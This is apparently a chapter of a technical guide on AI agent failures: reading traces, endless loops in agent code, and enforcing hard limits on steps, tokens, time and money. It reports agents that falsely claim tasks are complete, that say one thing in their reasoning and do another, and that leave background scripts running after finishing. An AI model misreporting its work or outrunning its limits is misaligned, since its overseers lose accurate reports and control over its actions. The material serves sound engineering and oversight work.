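Of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points on average, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. These models were told that the run had failed. When GPT-6.1 Sol was shown the same runs as they unfolded, without the outcome, its improvement dropped from 45.2 points to 30.6.

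A change that repairs a run doesn't always reveal the cause. Forcing the amount to $30 at step 9 would fix the lamp refund every time, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose $60. Engineers learn more by changing the suspected cause, such as the wording of the order record. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an open-source tool for such experiments. The tool can resample a step and measure how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

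Replay can also produce failures with a known origin. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. Experts therefore don't have to guess the decisive step, though inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

All of this assumes that the replay starts from the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of the model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in every state if they started with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. But they still differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed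 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have exposed the problem, so engineers should also compare an unchanged replay with the original run.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many traces include text that the model wrote before it acted. This text may not explain the action, because a model can act on something it never mentions and some providers hide most of the reasoning. In the lamp run, the model might write "refunding the damaged lamp in full" before step 9, which fits a misread price and a misread policy equally well.

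Sometimes a trace shows that an agent didn't do what it said it would. In one trace from Deshpande and colleagues, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a more accurate report either. Of the eight model families Advani compared on customer-service tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success reports, at 79% of its failures, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim that the task was complete instead of checking it.

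An engineer reading a single trace would have little reason to suspect that the apparent source of a claim can strongly affect what the model does with it. In an experiment described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models corrected these claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning.

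### What a trace does establish

The order and timing of operations, the arguments of each tool call and the tokens used are much more reliable evidence, because the runtime records them as they happen. The order of near-simultaneous spans is less certain, since clocks on different machines can disagree slightly. In the lamp run, a full trace proves that `get_order` returned the right quantity and total, that the figure of $60 first appeared in a tool call at step 5, and that the model asked for a $60 refund. That rules out a faulty database and a runtime that altered the amount, and gives the engineers a starting point for a replay.

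A trace can also expose faults that a check of the final result would miss. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. The shop can look for skipped policy checks by querying for any `issue_refund` span that has no earlier `check_policy` span for the same order.

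Uncertain diagnoses are more useful when combined across many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that methods which often blamed the wrong agent in a single log still identified the agent most often at fault across all the logs of their hand-built system. If the shop found fifty runs in which the agent refunded the full order total although only one of several items was damaged, it would have good reason to add a unit price to `get_order`, even before it knew the cause of each run.

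## Why do some agents never stop?

Suppose the refund agent keeps requesting order 4471 because the price is missing. If the runtime stops only when the model requests no more tools, the agent can go on until someone shuts it down or the account runs out of credit. A runtime that also counts steps could halt the agent after twelve.

An engineer can spot the missing counter by reading the code, but the lack of progress shows up only in a run, because it depends on how the model responds to a particular result. Either problem can occur without the other. An agent with no limit may complete thousands of refunds normally, and an agent with a strict limit may spend all its steps repeating one useless call.

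### Runs that make no progress

*DeLoop* (2026) narrowly defines a loop as an agent repeating an earlier tool call with identical arguments and getting the same result, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time.

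Some models often repeat the same call. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made exactly the same call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples. But a count of repeats can't by itself show that an agent is stuck. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

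*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. When the next useful step was hard for a model to learn but it could easily repeat something, such as an earlier fact, the model gave the repetition relatively more probability. Low temperatures made this worse, as did harder maths problems for most models. The experiments tested written reasoning, not tool calls. If tool calls follow the same pattern, agents will tend to repeat themselves on the cases that are hardest for them, which ordinary test cases may not include.

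### Six patterns of endless loop

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly work without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 and sorted them into six patterns. The last column below gives a hypothetical example of each pattern in the refund agent.

| Pattern | Confirmed | Share | In the refund agent |
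|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error | 17 | 25.0% | The runtime can't parse the model's reply, so it requests another until one parses |
| Repeated tool requests | 16 | 23.5% | The runtime calls the model again for as long as its replies contain tool calls |
| Agents messaging each other | 14 | 20.6% | The refund agent and a complaints agent answer each other's messages |
| Workflow cycle | 9 | 13.2% | A review stage sends each draft email back to the writing stage until it approves one |
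| Message re-entry | 7 | 10.3% | A confirmation email lands in the inbox that starts new runs |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 7.4% | The refund agent consults a fraud agent, which consults the refund agent |

A project called LiteRAG contains a typical retry loop. Its planner asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the answer. The code discards parser errors without counting them, and it also retries whenever it rejects a readable plan. If the model kept producing the same malformed plan, the planner would run indefinitely.

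NVIDIA's sample virtual assistant has a similar weakness, which Hou and colleagues classify as a tool-call loop. If the model's reply is empty, a `while True` loop adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so the history grows with every failure.

Loops between agents are harder to see, because each agent is only answering a message. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher instructed two agents to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol. The researcher owned neither agent, so an outsider had started the loop at the owner's expense. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly what the refund agent reads in four kettle refunds, so a spending alert could easily miss a loop that slow.

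Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by one agent with another as its manager. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic responded with firmer prompts, which made long conversations less likely but did not limit their length.

Workflow cycles may not look like loops in the source code. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs, a developer defines stages and the connections between them. One connection from the model to a tool and another back to the model form a cycle without any `while` or `for`. LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the 68 confirmed failures.

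When two agents can call each other as tools, a step limit on each agent may not stop them from looping. If every call starts a new step count, the two can call each other indefinitely without either exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint from users of the CrewAI framework that its delegation setting led to an infinite loop.

### The bisheng loop

The main example in the study by Hou and colleagues comes from bisheng, an open-source project that can send requests to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In simplified form, the code is:

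```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or finish_reason is "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply's finish reason
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the tool is $web_search:
            add reply and the call's arguments to messages
        else:
            leave the inner loop
return reply
```

The finish reason `tool_calls` means the model stopped writing so it could request a tool. When the model requests a web search, which Moonshot's servers carry out, the code adds the request to the history and calls the model again. The outer loop has no cap on passes and no time limit, so it ends only when a reply has a different finish reason, such as the one for an ordinary answer.

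The sample code in Kimi's web search guide has the same loop condition, also without a cap, so bisheng's developers may well have started from there. Looping itself is reasonable because, according to Kimi's guide to tool calls, the model usually makes more than one call, first to search and then to fetch the pages it found.

In the web search guide's example, one search added 13,046 tokens to the prompt. If every search added as much and the results stayed in the history, the model would read about 38 million tokens in total before the prompt outgrew the one-million-token window of Kimi K3, the model in the sample. The provider would then reject the request, and the error would probably end the loop. Moonshot also charges a fee for each search.

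The bisheng code also allows a loop that would never end by filling the context window. If the model requests a tool other than `$web_search`, the code leaves the inner loop without adding anything to `messages`, but the finish reason is still `tool_calls`. The outer loop therefore sends the same messages again, and the model may well make the same request. Moonshot's sample code handles this case better by adding an error message to the history when the requested tool is unknown.

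### Why an exit is not a bound

The bisheng loop has an exit that depends on the model's output, and in ordinary use the model probably reaches it after a search or two. If the model requests another tool after each step with probability *q*, regardless of what happened before, the chance that a run lasts more than *n* steps is *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.8, a run takes five steps on average, like the kettle refund, and lasts more than 100 steps about once in five billion runs.

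Real steps aren't independent, though. An agent that can't repair a broken record sees nearly the same history at every step, so it is likely to make nearly the same choice. If *q* rises to 0.999 in that situation, 37% of runs last more than 1,000 steps. Tests on ordinary orders would measure only the *q* of 0.8.

A counter doesn't depend on the model in this way. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a loop with a limit of *n* steps ends within *n* steps, whatever the model's output. The proof is by induction. A loop with a limit of 0 stops at once. After one step, a loop with a limit of *n* becomes a loop with a limit of *n* − 1, which ends within *n* − 1 steps by the same argument.

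The proof assumes that every model and tool call eventually returns, so a tool that hangs can still hold up a run forever. Reaching the limit also doesn't complete the task. Liu calls stopping this way a forced truncation, as opposed to a clean termination.

Liu also derives a maximum cost of *n* times the price of the most expensive call, so twenty steps at $0.01 per call would cost at most $0.20. The formula assumes one call per step, but the refund agent usually makes a model call and a tool call per step, and the accounting agent probably made many more. A team should instead multiply *n* by the cost of the most expensive step, with the longest possible prompt.

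Hou and colleagues treat a bound as effective only if it constrains the path that repeats, a property they call bound coverage. Each pass through the loop must use up part of a fixed allowance of steps, time or money, and the code must stop when the allowance runs out.

Suppose the refund agent may take up to twelve steps per attempt, and a second model reviews each attempt and triggers another until one passes. The limit applies to the loop within an attempt, but the count resets with each new attempt, so the total number of steps has no limit.

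Some loops keep running after the agent has finished. In another experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher instructed an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch whether the file went stale. The agent started two background scripts, neither with an end condition, and announced that the setup was complete. Because the agent had already finished, a limit on its steps would not have stopped the scripts, which needed their own time limit.

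### How IAL-Scan looks for uncovered loops

An agent's configuration file often doesn't show whether a loop has a limit. Liu built a checker for these files and ran it on 835 configurations from GitHub. It flagged 94.1% as structurally incomplete, but only 54% of its warnings were correct when it read the configuration alone, because many projects keep part of the logic in Python code. On samples where it also read the Python code, 96% to 100% of its warnings were correct.

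IAL-Scan, the scanner built by Hou and colleagues, works from the Python code. It parses a project's files and extracts the parts that bear on repetition:

- loops, retries and routing decisions
- calls to models, tools and other agents
- places where stored data grows, such as additions to the message history
- limits and exits

It also models eight agent frameworks, so it can record, for example, that a tool registered in one file can run when the framework calls it from another.

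The scanner then builds a graph whose nodes are the points that control repetition, the costly calls, the growing data, and the functions or workflows that contain them. Edges show how execution can pass between nodes. For bisheng, the outer loop, the model call and the addition to `messages` each become a node, and an edge marks the return to the top of the loop.

Next, IAL-Scan finds the graph's strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can reach every other. Execution can loop repeatedly within such a group. The scanner ignores exits and limits at this stage because they only affect whether the loop stops. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it and looping through it leads to agent actions, costly calls or growing data. It discards ordinary loops, such as one that pages through a list of results.

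For each remaining cycle, the scanner identifies what controls whether it continues and checks whether a bound covers it. It labels bisheng's exit as dependent on the model and doesn't count it as a bound. A framework's default limit counts, but no limit counts if the developer has disabled it or the repeating path bypasses it.

GPT-5.5 then reads the relevant code for ambiguous candidates. It can recommend dismissing a candidate, for instance because the code is only a test, but it can't add new ones. Two researchers independently review whatever is left.

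### What the scan found

IAL-Scan produced 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In the other six reports, the loop was real but had a limit that the scanner missed. For example, one agent relied on a default of three iterations, and other workflows kept a counter outside the loop body. Of the 68 confirmed failures, 65 could run up model costs and 19 could fill the context window.

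The researchers also switched off parts of the scanner to see what each contributed. Without the check for bound coverage, the scanner found 60 of the 68 failures and raised ten false alarms instead of six. Without the framework models, it found 61 and raised 215 false alarms. This fits the observation that many of these loops exist only in a framework's connections.

OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, did worse than IAL-Scan. Hou and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5 for up to three minutes per project. It found 50 of the 68 failures among 140 alerts, hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. The same model found only 23 failures when given one file at a time, with caps on the number and length of files.

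However, the comparison favours IAL-Scan because it covers only the 264 projects in which the scanner had already produced a candidate. The list of 68 failures also contains only those the scanner had reported, so the scanner could not have missed any. A newer coding agent given more than three minutes would probably close some of the gap, and the extra tokens would matter little to a team with one agent to check.

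### How common are these loops?

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, which is probably an undercount. The scanner covers only Python and eight frameworks, so it can miss agents with a hand-written runtime. By design, it also excludes runs that make no progress but stop at a limit, such as twelve identical calls to `get_order` under a limit of twelve.

To look for missed cases, the researchers reviewed 239 code locations that the two comparison methods had flagged but IAL-Scan hadn't. Seven were real failures, mainly in LangGraph cycles, hand-written tool loops and conversations between agents. But the comparison methods ran only on the 264 projects with candidates, so this search didn't cover the other 6,285.

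The GPT-5.5 filter may also have dismissed real failures. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The manual review that Hou and colleagues describe covers the 74 reports and the extra alerts from the comparison methods, but not all of the 266 candidates the filter dismissed in the main run.

The count of 68 may also overstate the danger. The researchers read the code and confirmed that it permits each loop, but they didn't make the agents loop. A company may have a spending cap or a server timeout that doesn't appear in the repository, so some of these loops may never run away in practice.

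Bug reports suggest that endless loops are rare, or at least that developers rarely report them. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,268 problems that developers had posted online. An endless loop was the effect in 0.9% of the Stack Overflow cases and 0.5% of the GitHub cases, while crashes made up 60.6% and 47%. A crash is easier to notice than a loop that runs in the background. These percentages are shares of reported bugs, so the closeness of the loop figures to the 0.7% of projects is a coincidence.

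A low average rate is weak reassurance for a single team, because one runaway loop can cost as much as the accounting agent's. Even a limit the team has written into its code may not work. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, and in 14 of them the framework silently ignored a user's setting. Its example is a GPU setting, but a step limit could fail the same way, and someone reading only the project's own code would think the loop was safe. A team can test for this by replacing the model with a stub that requests another tool call at every step and checking that the run stops at the limit.

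## Which hard limits exist, and where must they be enforced?

A limit of twelve steps stops the refund agent from looking up order 4471 forever. It doesn't stop a single step from sending two hundred requests, or the agent from waiting on a payment service that never responds. These failures use up steps, requests and time respectively, so a runtime needs a hard limit on each and must stop the run before any action that would exceed one.

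### Eight limits and what they miss

| Limit | What it counts | Failure it catches | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Passes through the decision loop | The agent keeps requesting an order with no price | One step requests 200 tool calls |
| Calls per tool | Calls to one named tool | The agent calls `issue_refund` twice for one kettle | The agent loops through other tools |
| Retries | Attempts at the same failed call | The runtime keeps resending a request to a broken service | The model requests the same call again in its next step |
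| Delegation depth | Agents in the chain from the first to the current one | The refund agent and a fraud agent keep consulting each other | One agent starts 1,000 others directly |
| Parallel agents | Agents running at the same time | A complaint about 300 orders starts 300 agents at once | The 300 agents run one after another |
| Tokens | Text the models read and write | A growing history makes every step more expensive | A paid tool runs up charges without using tokens |
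| Money | Charges for model calls and paid tools | The accounting agent's thousands of paid calls | A cheap loop runs for days |
| Elapsed time | Seconds since the run began | A tool call never returns | A fast loop spends $50,000 within the hour |

A depth limit does not restrict how many workflows can be started at once. In ordinary workflow software, Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a setting that terminates workflows once they have scheduled themselves or each other too many times in a row. A workflow that keeps scheduling itself soon reaches the limit. But if one workflow schedules a thousand others at once, each is only one level down, so the limit lets them all run.

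A retry limit also applies to each tool call separately, so it doesn't cap the total number of attempts in a run. LangChain's add-on for retrying tools makes two retries by default after the first attempt, with waits of about one and two seconds. If all three attempts fail, the runtime by default passes an error message to the model, which may call the same tool in its next step and start three more attempts. Over twelve steps, a broken payment service could receive 36 requests.

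### The stopping rule

For each limit *i*, let *uᵢ* be the amount the run has used so far, *mᵢ* the most that the next action could use, and *Lᵢ* the limit. The runtime refuses the action and stops the run if

*uᵢ + mᵢ > Lᵢ for any i*

For a step limit, *mᵢ* is 1. For a spending limit, the runtime can calculate a maximum before it sends the request, because it knows the length of the prompt and can cap the length of the answer. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with 4,000 input tokens and at most 1,000 output tokens then costs no more than 1.8 cents.

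As pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
before each model call and each tool call:
    for each limit:
        if used + most this action could use > limit:
            record which limit stopped the run
            stop
    run the action, with a timeout no longer than the time left
    add what the action really used
```

The runtime has to check its limits before each action, not just at the start of each step. A model can request ten refunds in a single reply, and a runtime that checks only once per step would carry out all ten.

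Tool calls need their own timeouts because a check between actions can't interrupt an action already under way. In a developer forum, a LangChain user shared a 30-second limit that compares the clock with the start time before each model call. If `get_order` hangs, the check never runs because the agent never reaches the next model call. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, lists an error for a tool that exceeds its timeout. If a payment call times out, the payment may still have gone through.

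### What the frameworks count

Most agent frameworks have at least one such limit built in, but some leave it switched off. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the default for its Agents SDK, but a copy of the SDK's reference published by Tessl lists it as 10 turns. The automation company UiPath announced a similar setting for its agents in December 2025 (*Agents release notes*, 2025).

| Product | Setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
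|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Recursion limit | Super-steps | 25 | Raises an error |
| LangChain | Model call limit | Model calls, per run or per conversation | None | Ends the run, or raises an error |
| LangChain | Tool call limit | Calls to all tools or to one | None | Blocks the call and lets the model continue |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls, each with its tool calls | 10 | Raises an error, or returns a prepared answer |
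| UiPath agents | Max. iterations | Reasoning loops | Developer chooses 1 to 100 | Stops the agent |

Other frameworks have comparable settings, but defaults change between releases. In versions from 2025, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) raised an error after 500 model calls unless the developer chose another number. CrewAI had an iteration limit at which the agent had to give its best answer. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK offered a turn limit and a dollar limit, both off by default. Microsoft's AutoGen let a team of agents run indefinitely unless the developer set a turn limit or another stopping condition. Microsoft has since introduced a successor to AutoGen, called Agent Framework. Developers should check the defaults in their installed version.

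The numbers in the table are hard to compare. LangGraph's limit counts super-steps, which are rounds in which the framework runs every stage that is due, in parallel if there are several. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi was puzzled that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had finished normally under a limit of 50. Another forum member, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code of the JavaScript version that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls are in it. The run had therefore used only about 33 to 35 super-steps.

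Some add-ons use up super-steps too. If *a* of them run once per run and *b* run at every model call, the reply gives the largest number of model calls as

*N = (limit − a) / (b + 2), rounded down*

LangGraph's default limit of 25 allows an agent 12 model calls without such add-ons, only slightly more than OpenAI's 10 turns. Adding one function before each model call and another after it cuts the number to six. The kettle refund would still finish within the limit, but the nine-step run with the lamps would now fail, even though the limit itself is unchanged.

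Suppose a customer complains about four orders and the model handles them in batches. It requests four order records, then four policy checks, then four refunds, then one email, and finally writes a closing note. That run takes five turns in OpenAI's kit, ten super-steps in LangGraph, and 13 tool calls. A limit of ten would allow or stop the run depending on which of these it counts.

A setting can also fail to take effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a developer posting as rkauf had set a limit of 100 that worked locally, but the deployed app still stopped at 25, which at least erred on the safe side. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a riskier case, in which a component rejects any value below 25 and falls back to another setting or the default, so a developer who enters 12 gets a higher limit than intended.

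### Why a step limit is a poor token limit

Suppose an agent starts with a context of 4,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500. Over *n* steps the model reads

*4,000n + 750n(n − 1)* tokens

That comes to 107,500 input tokens for 10 steps and 7,825,000 for 100. A team that raises its step limit from 10 to 100 to accommodate long tasks therefore allows about 73 times as many input tokens per run. At $2 per million tokens, without any discount for cached text, the maximum input cost per run rises from about 22 cents to $15.65.

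A token limit controls this directly. With a limit of 500,000 input tokens, the same agent completes 23 steps, reading 471,500 tokens in total. The 38,500-token prompt for step 24 would bring the total to 510,000, so the runtime refuses the call. If a tool result is unexpectedly large, the agent gets fewer steps, whereas a step limit would count that step the same as any other.

### Nested limits multiply

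Suppose the refund agent may take ten steps, and in each one it asks a fraud agent to examine the order. The fraud agent may also take ten steps. If it fails, the runtime starts it again, up to three attempts in total. Each of these limits looks strict, but together they allow

*10 outer steps × 10 inner steps × 3 attempts = 300 inner model calls*

The refund agent's own ten model calls come on top. If it requests two fraud checks per step, the maximum doubles to 600.

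The forum question *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry* describes a main agent that hands complex work to a second agent, which sometimes exceeds its recursion limit. The developers want the main agent to catch the error and either retry with different parameters or fall back to something safer. Retrying makes sense if the parameters caused the error, but each retry lets the second agent use its full recursion limit again.

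A low limit may even encourage nesting. Cloudflare runs long workflows for other companies and used to cap each one at 1,024 steps. *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (Cloudflare, 2026) announces a higher default of 10,000 on paid plans and lists as one benefit that complex jobs no longer need recursive or child workflows. Each child workflow has its own step count, so the old cap did not limit the total steps in a job that a developer had split up.

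The remedy is one limit for the whole task. If the refund agent's task may use 40 model calls, the calls made by every fraud check, including retries, must count toward those 40. The runtime passes the same counter to each new agent instead of creating another. Advice in the forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* partly follows this approach by combining a global cap with counters for tool calls and calls to other agents.

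LangChain explains that in LangGraph, one stage can produce a list and start a worker for every item in the same super-step. A list of 500 orders would start 500 workers but add only one to the count toward the recursion limit. For agents that start many others, LangChain recommends setting this limit high so that it doesn't cut off long runs, which is reasonable only if another limit caps spending.

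### Limits outside the agent

An instruction in the prompt to stop after twelve steps is not a hard limit, because the model may not follow it. The runtime's checks are reliable for requests that pass through the runtime. But if the agent has a tool for running code, that code can call a paid service directly, and the runtime counts only one tool call. A background script can also keep making requests after the run ends.

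To cover these cases, a company can put a gateway between its agents and the paid services they use. The gateway holds the real access keys, so requests that bypass it fail. LiteLLM is a gateway for model calls. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, an administrator can cap both the number of calls and the dollars spent in one session. In its example, once a session reaches 25 calls or $5, the gateway rejects further requests with error 429, "Too Many Requests".

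The agent's runtime should end the run when a 429 response has the error type `budget_exceeded`. Many programs instead treat a 429 as a temporary overload and resend the request after a pause.

The gateway identifies a session by an ID that the caller sends with each request. LiteLLM has an option to reject calls that lack one, but the limit still depends on the caller using the same ID for the whole session. A runtime that creates a new ID for every attempt gets a new $5 budget each time. The counters also expire after an hour by default. If that hour runs from the first call, a slow loop could make 25 calls an hour, or 600 a day, without being refused. Teams whose agents run for more than an hour should extend the expiry time.

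The shop's payment code should limit how much money `issue_refund` sends to customers, because LiteLLM's caps count model calls and their cost, not refunds. The payment code could refuse a second refund for the same order and cap the total that the agent may pay out in a day. It applies those rules to every request, whichever agent or script sent it.

Daily limits also catch loops made of many short runs, each of which may stay well within its own budget. This can happen when confirmation emails keep triggering new runs. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends separate budgets for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day, with automatic cut-offs.

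### Twenty workers and one budget

Before each call, LiteLLM compares the money already spent with the budget, and it adds the call's cost after the call succeeds. Its sample error message shows $5.0032 spent against a budget of $5.00, so the last call took spending over the budget by about a third of a cent. When an agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot can't exceed the price of one call.

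Parallel calls make it much larger. Suppose twenty workers share a budget of $50, of which they have already spent $49. All twenty check the total at nearly the same moment. Each reads $49, which is below the limit, and makes a call that costs $2. The total reaches

*$49 + 20 × $2 = $89*

Every worker followed the rule, but none of the checks took account of the calls that the other workers were about to make.

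The runtime can prevent this by reserving the cost first:

```
reserve(maximum cost):
    as one indivisible operation:
        if spent + reserved + maximum cost > budget: refuse
        reserved = reserved + maximum cost

after the call:
    as one indivisible operation:
        reserved = reserved − maximum cost
        spent = spent + actual cost
```

The first worker now requests a $2 reservation. The runtime rejects the request because $49 + $2 is more than $50, and it rejects the other nineteen for the same reason, so spending stays at $49. If the workers had spent only $45, the first two would have received their reservations, bringing the total to $49, and the other eighteen would have had to wait or stop.

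"Indivisible" means that no other worker can read or change the totals between the check and the update. Without that guarantee, twenty workers could all pass the check before any of them recorded a reservation, and the total could reach $89 again. Databases commonly offer a conditional update that performs the check and the update as a single step.

Reservations sometimes make the limit stricter than necessary. If a call can cost up to $2 but usually costs 50 cents, a team with $10 left can run only five calls at once, although twenty would probably fit. The unused part of each reservation becomes available again as soon as the call finishes. If a worker crashes, the runtime should keep its reservation until a person or an automated process has checked whether the provider charged for the call.

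### Why a billing alert is not a hard limit

A billing alert can arrive a day late, and even an instant alert would let calls continue until a person or another program stopped them.

The threshold is another weakness. Suppose a company sets an alert at $8,000 a month for all its agents and has spent $1,000 by the fifth. A runaway agent can then spend another $7,000 before the alert goes off, even if the figures are up to date. Near the end of the month, normal spending might set off the same alert.

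AWS places account-wide budgets with basic alerts at the second of five maturity levels in its guide, and automatic limits on iterations, tokens and spending at the third. It also wants teams to detect unusual spending within minutes instead of finding it in billing data days later.

At the higher levels, AWS favours slowing an agent down over shutting it off, so that it can keep working. This suits a busy agent, but a stuck one can still run up a large bill. At the accounting agent's average price of about $3.30 per call, a loop slowed to one call a minute would still cost around $4,750 a day, so a team that slows its agents down also needs a cap on total spending.

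### What happens when a run reaches a limit

Suppose a limit stops the kettle refund after step 3. The $40 has gone out, but the customer has received no email. What the shop should do next depends on what the runtime returns.

The simplest response is to raise an error, as LangGraph does when a run has used up its steps, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. An error shows that the agent didn't finish, but it can hide what the agent did. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's kit reported that they couldn't retrieve the last tool result after the error, although the agent had completed some of the work. The developer caught the error and tried one more round, which raised it again. According to a copy of the reference published by Tessl, OpenAI's errors have a field with details of the run, so the information may be there. In LangGraph,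 a program that receives the state after every super-step can keep the most recent copy. In the kettle example, that copy would include the accepted refund.

A runtime can also end the run with a final answer. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a LangGraph agent can track its remaining steps and finish normally before the error occurs. In OpenAI's kit, the developer can supply a function that returns a prepared message at the turn limit. The sample message tells the user that the agent couldn't finish and asks for a narrower request. The kettle's owner might reasonably conclude from this that no refund had gone out and ask for one again, so the shop should build the message from the recorded tool results.

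Letting the model write this last answer gives a more natural message, but it takes another model call, so the runtime has to reserve part of the budget for it. The message could also be false. In Advani's customer-service runs, agents made many confident claims about actions they had never completed, and an agent that has to finish early may well make the same mistake.

By default, LangChain's tool call limit instead blocks excess calls, returns an error message to the model and lets the run continue. If the shop allows one call to `issue_refund` per run, the agent can still send its email after that call, as the shop wants. But the run then ends only when the model ends it, so a model that keeps requesting blocked refunds can continue indefinitely. This setting therefore also needs a limit on model calls. LangChain can also end the run at once, but only when the limit applies to a single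 tool, and it raises an error if the model has requested other tools in the same reply.

For expensive or irreversible actions, the runtime can pause until a person responds. LangChain has an add-on that holds selected tool calls until someone approves, edits or rejects them, and a team could build a similar pause for a run that reaches its budget. In the kettle case, the reviewer would see that the refund had been accepted and could allow one more step for the email. This works for a few cases a day, but if hundreds of runs reach the limit during an outage, the reviewers will either fall behind or start approving without reading.

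An agent run can be paused and resumed only if its state is saved. LangGraph can save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, at each step. In the thread started by nirgi, pawel-twardziak describes the recursion error as a pause for agents with checkpoints, since the developer can continue from the last checkpoint with a higher limit. A person should normally decide whether to continue. If a program automatically resumes every stopped run with a fresh limit, the run's total length is no longer bounded, so the runtime should also cap the number of resumptions or keep counting from the old total.

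A checkpoint contains the information the runtime had when it saved the state. If the limit cut off `issue_refund` while the payment service was still processing it, the checkpoint may show no refund even though the money has moved. The runtime therefore has to check with the payment service before it resumes.

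## How high should a limit be, and when is an agent stuck?

The refund agent's limit of twelve steps has been a guess so far. To replace it with a measured figure, the shop's engineers need to know how many steps successful runs take and how much failed runs cost, both of which they can get from test traces.

### Measuring under a generous ceiling

When a limit ends a run at step 12, the trace shows only that the agent had not finished by then. It might have finished at step 13 or never. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. If the shop ran all its tests under a limit of 12, every successful run in its traces would have 12 steps or fewer, so the limit would look high enough even if it had cut off many runs that would have succeeded.

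The first tests therefore need a ceiling far above the expected length. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the ceiling was 350 steps and 210 minutes, and only 42 of 1,749 attempts failed by reaching it. A ceiling that looks high enough can still be too low. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) set a ceiling of 40,000 tokens per task for an agent that repairs small programs. That was about 26 times the budget they planned to test, but a quarter of the runs still hit the ceiling.

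A team with older traces recorded under different limits can combine them in a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics that *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies to agents. For each step, the method calculates the share of still-active runs that end there. A run cut off at step 12 counts as active until step 12 and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when it would have ended. The method assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how the run would have continued. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts this assumption for step limits fixed in advance, but not for runs that ended because a program couldn't parse the model's reply.

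### A worked example

Suppose the shop makes 200 test runs with a limit of 60 steps each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the runs have only six different lengths. The first prompt has 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. The model costs $2 per million input tokens, and we ignore output costs and discounts for cached text.

| Steps | Successful runs | Failed runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
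| 5 | 96 | 2 | $0.03 |
| 8 | 52 | 3 | $0.06 |
| 12 | 20 | 3 | $0.11 |
| 16 | 9 | 4 | $0.18 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | $0.56 |
| 60 (ceiling) | 0 | 6 | $2.01 |

The six runs that hit the ceiling make up 3% of the runs and 46% of the total cost of $26.09.

The engineers can now plot success against budget. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, uses a curve of this kind:

*S(b) = share of all runs that succeeded with a cost of at most b*

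When *b* is measured in steps, the refund agent's curve rises from 48% at 5 steps to 74% at 8, 84% at 12, 88.5% at 16 and 90% at 30, then stays flat.

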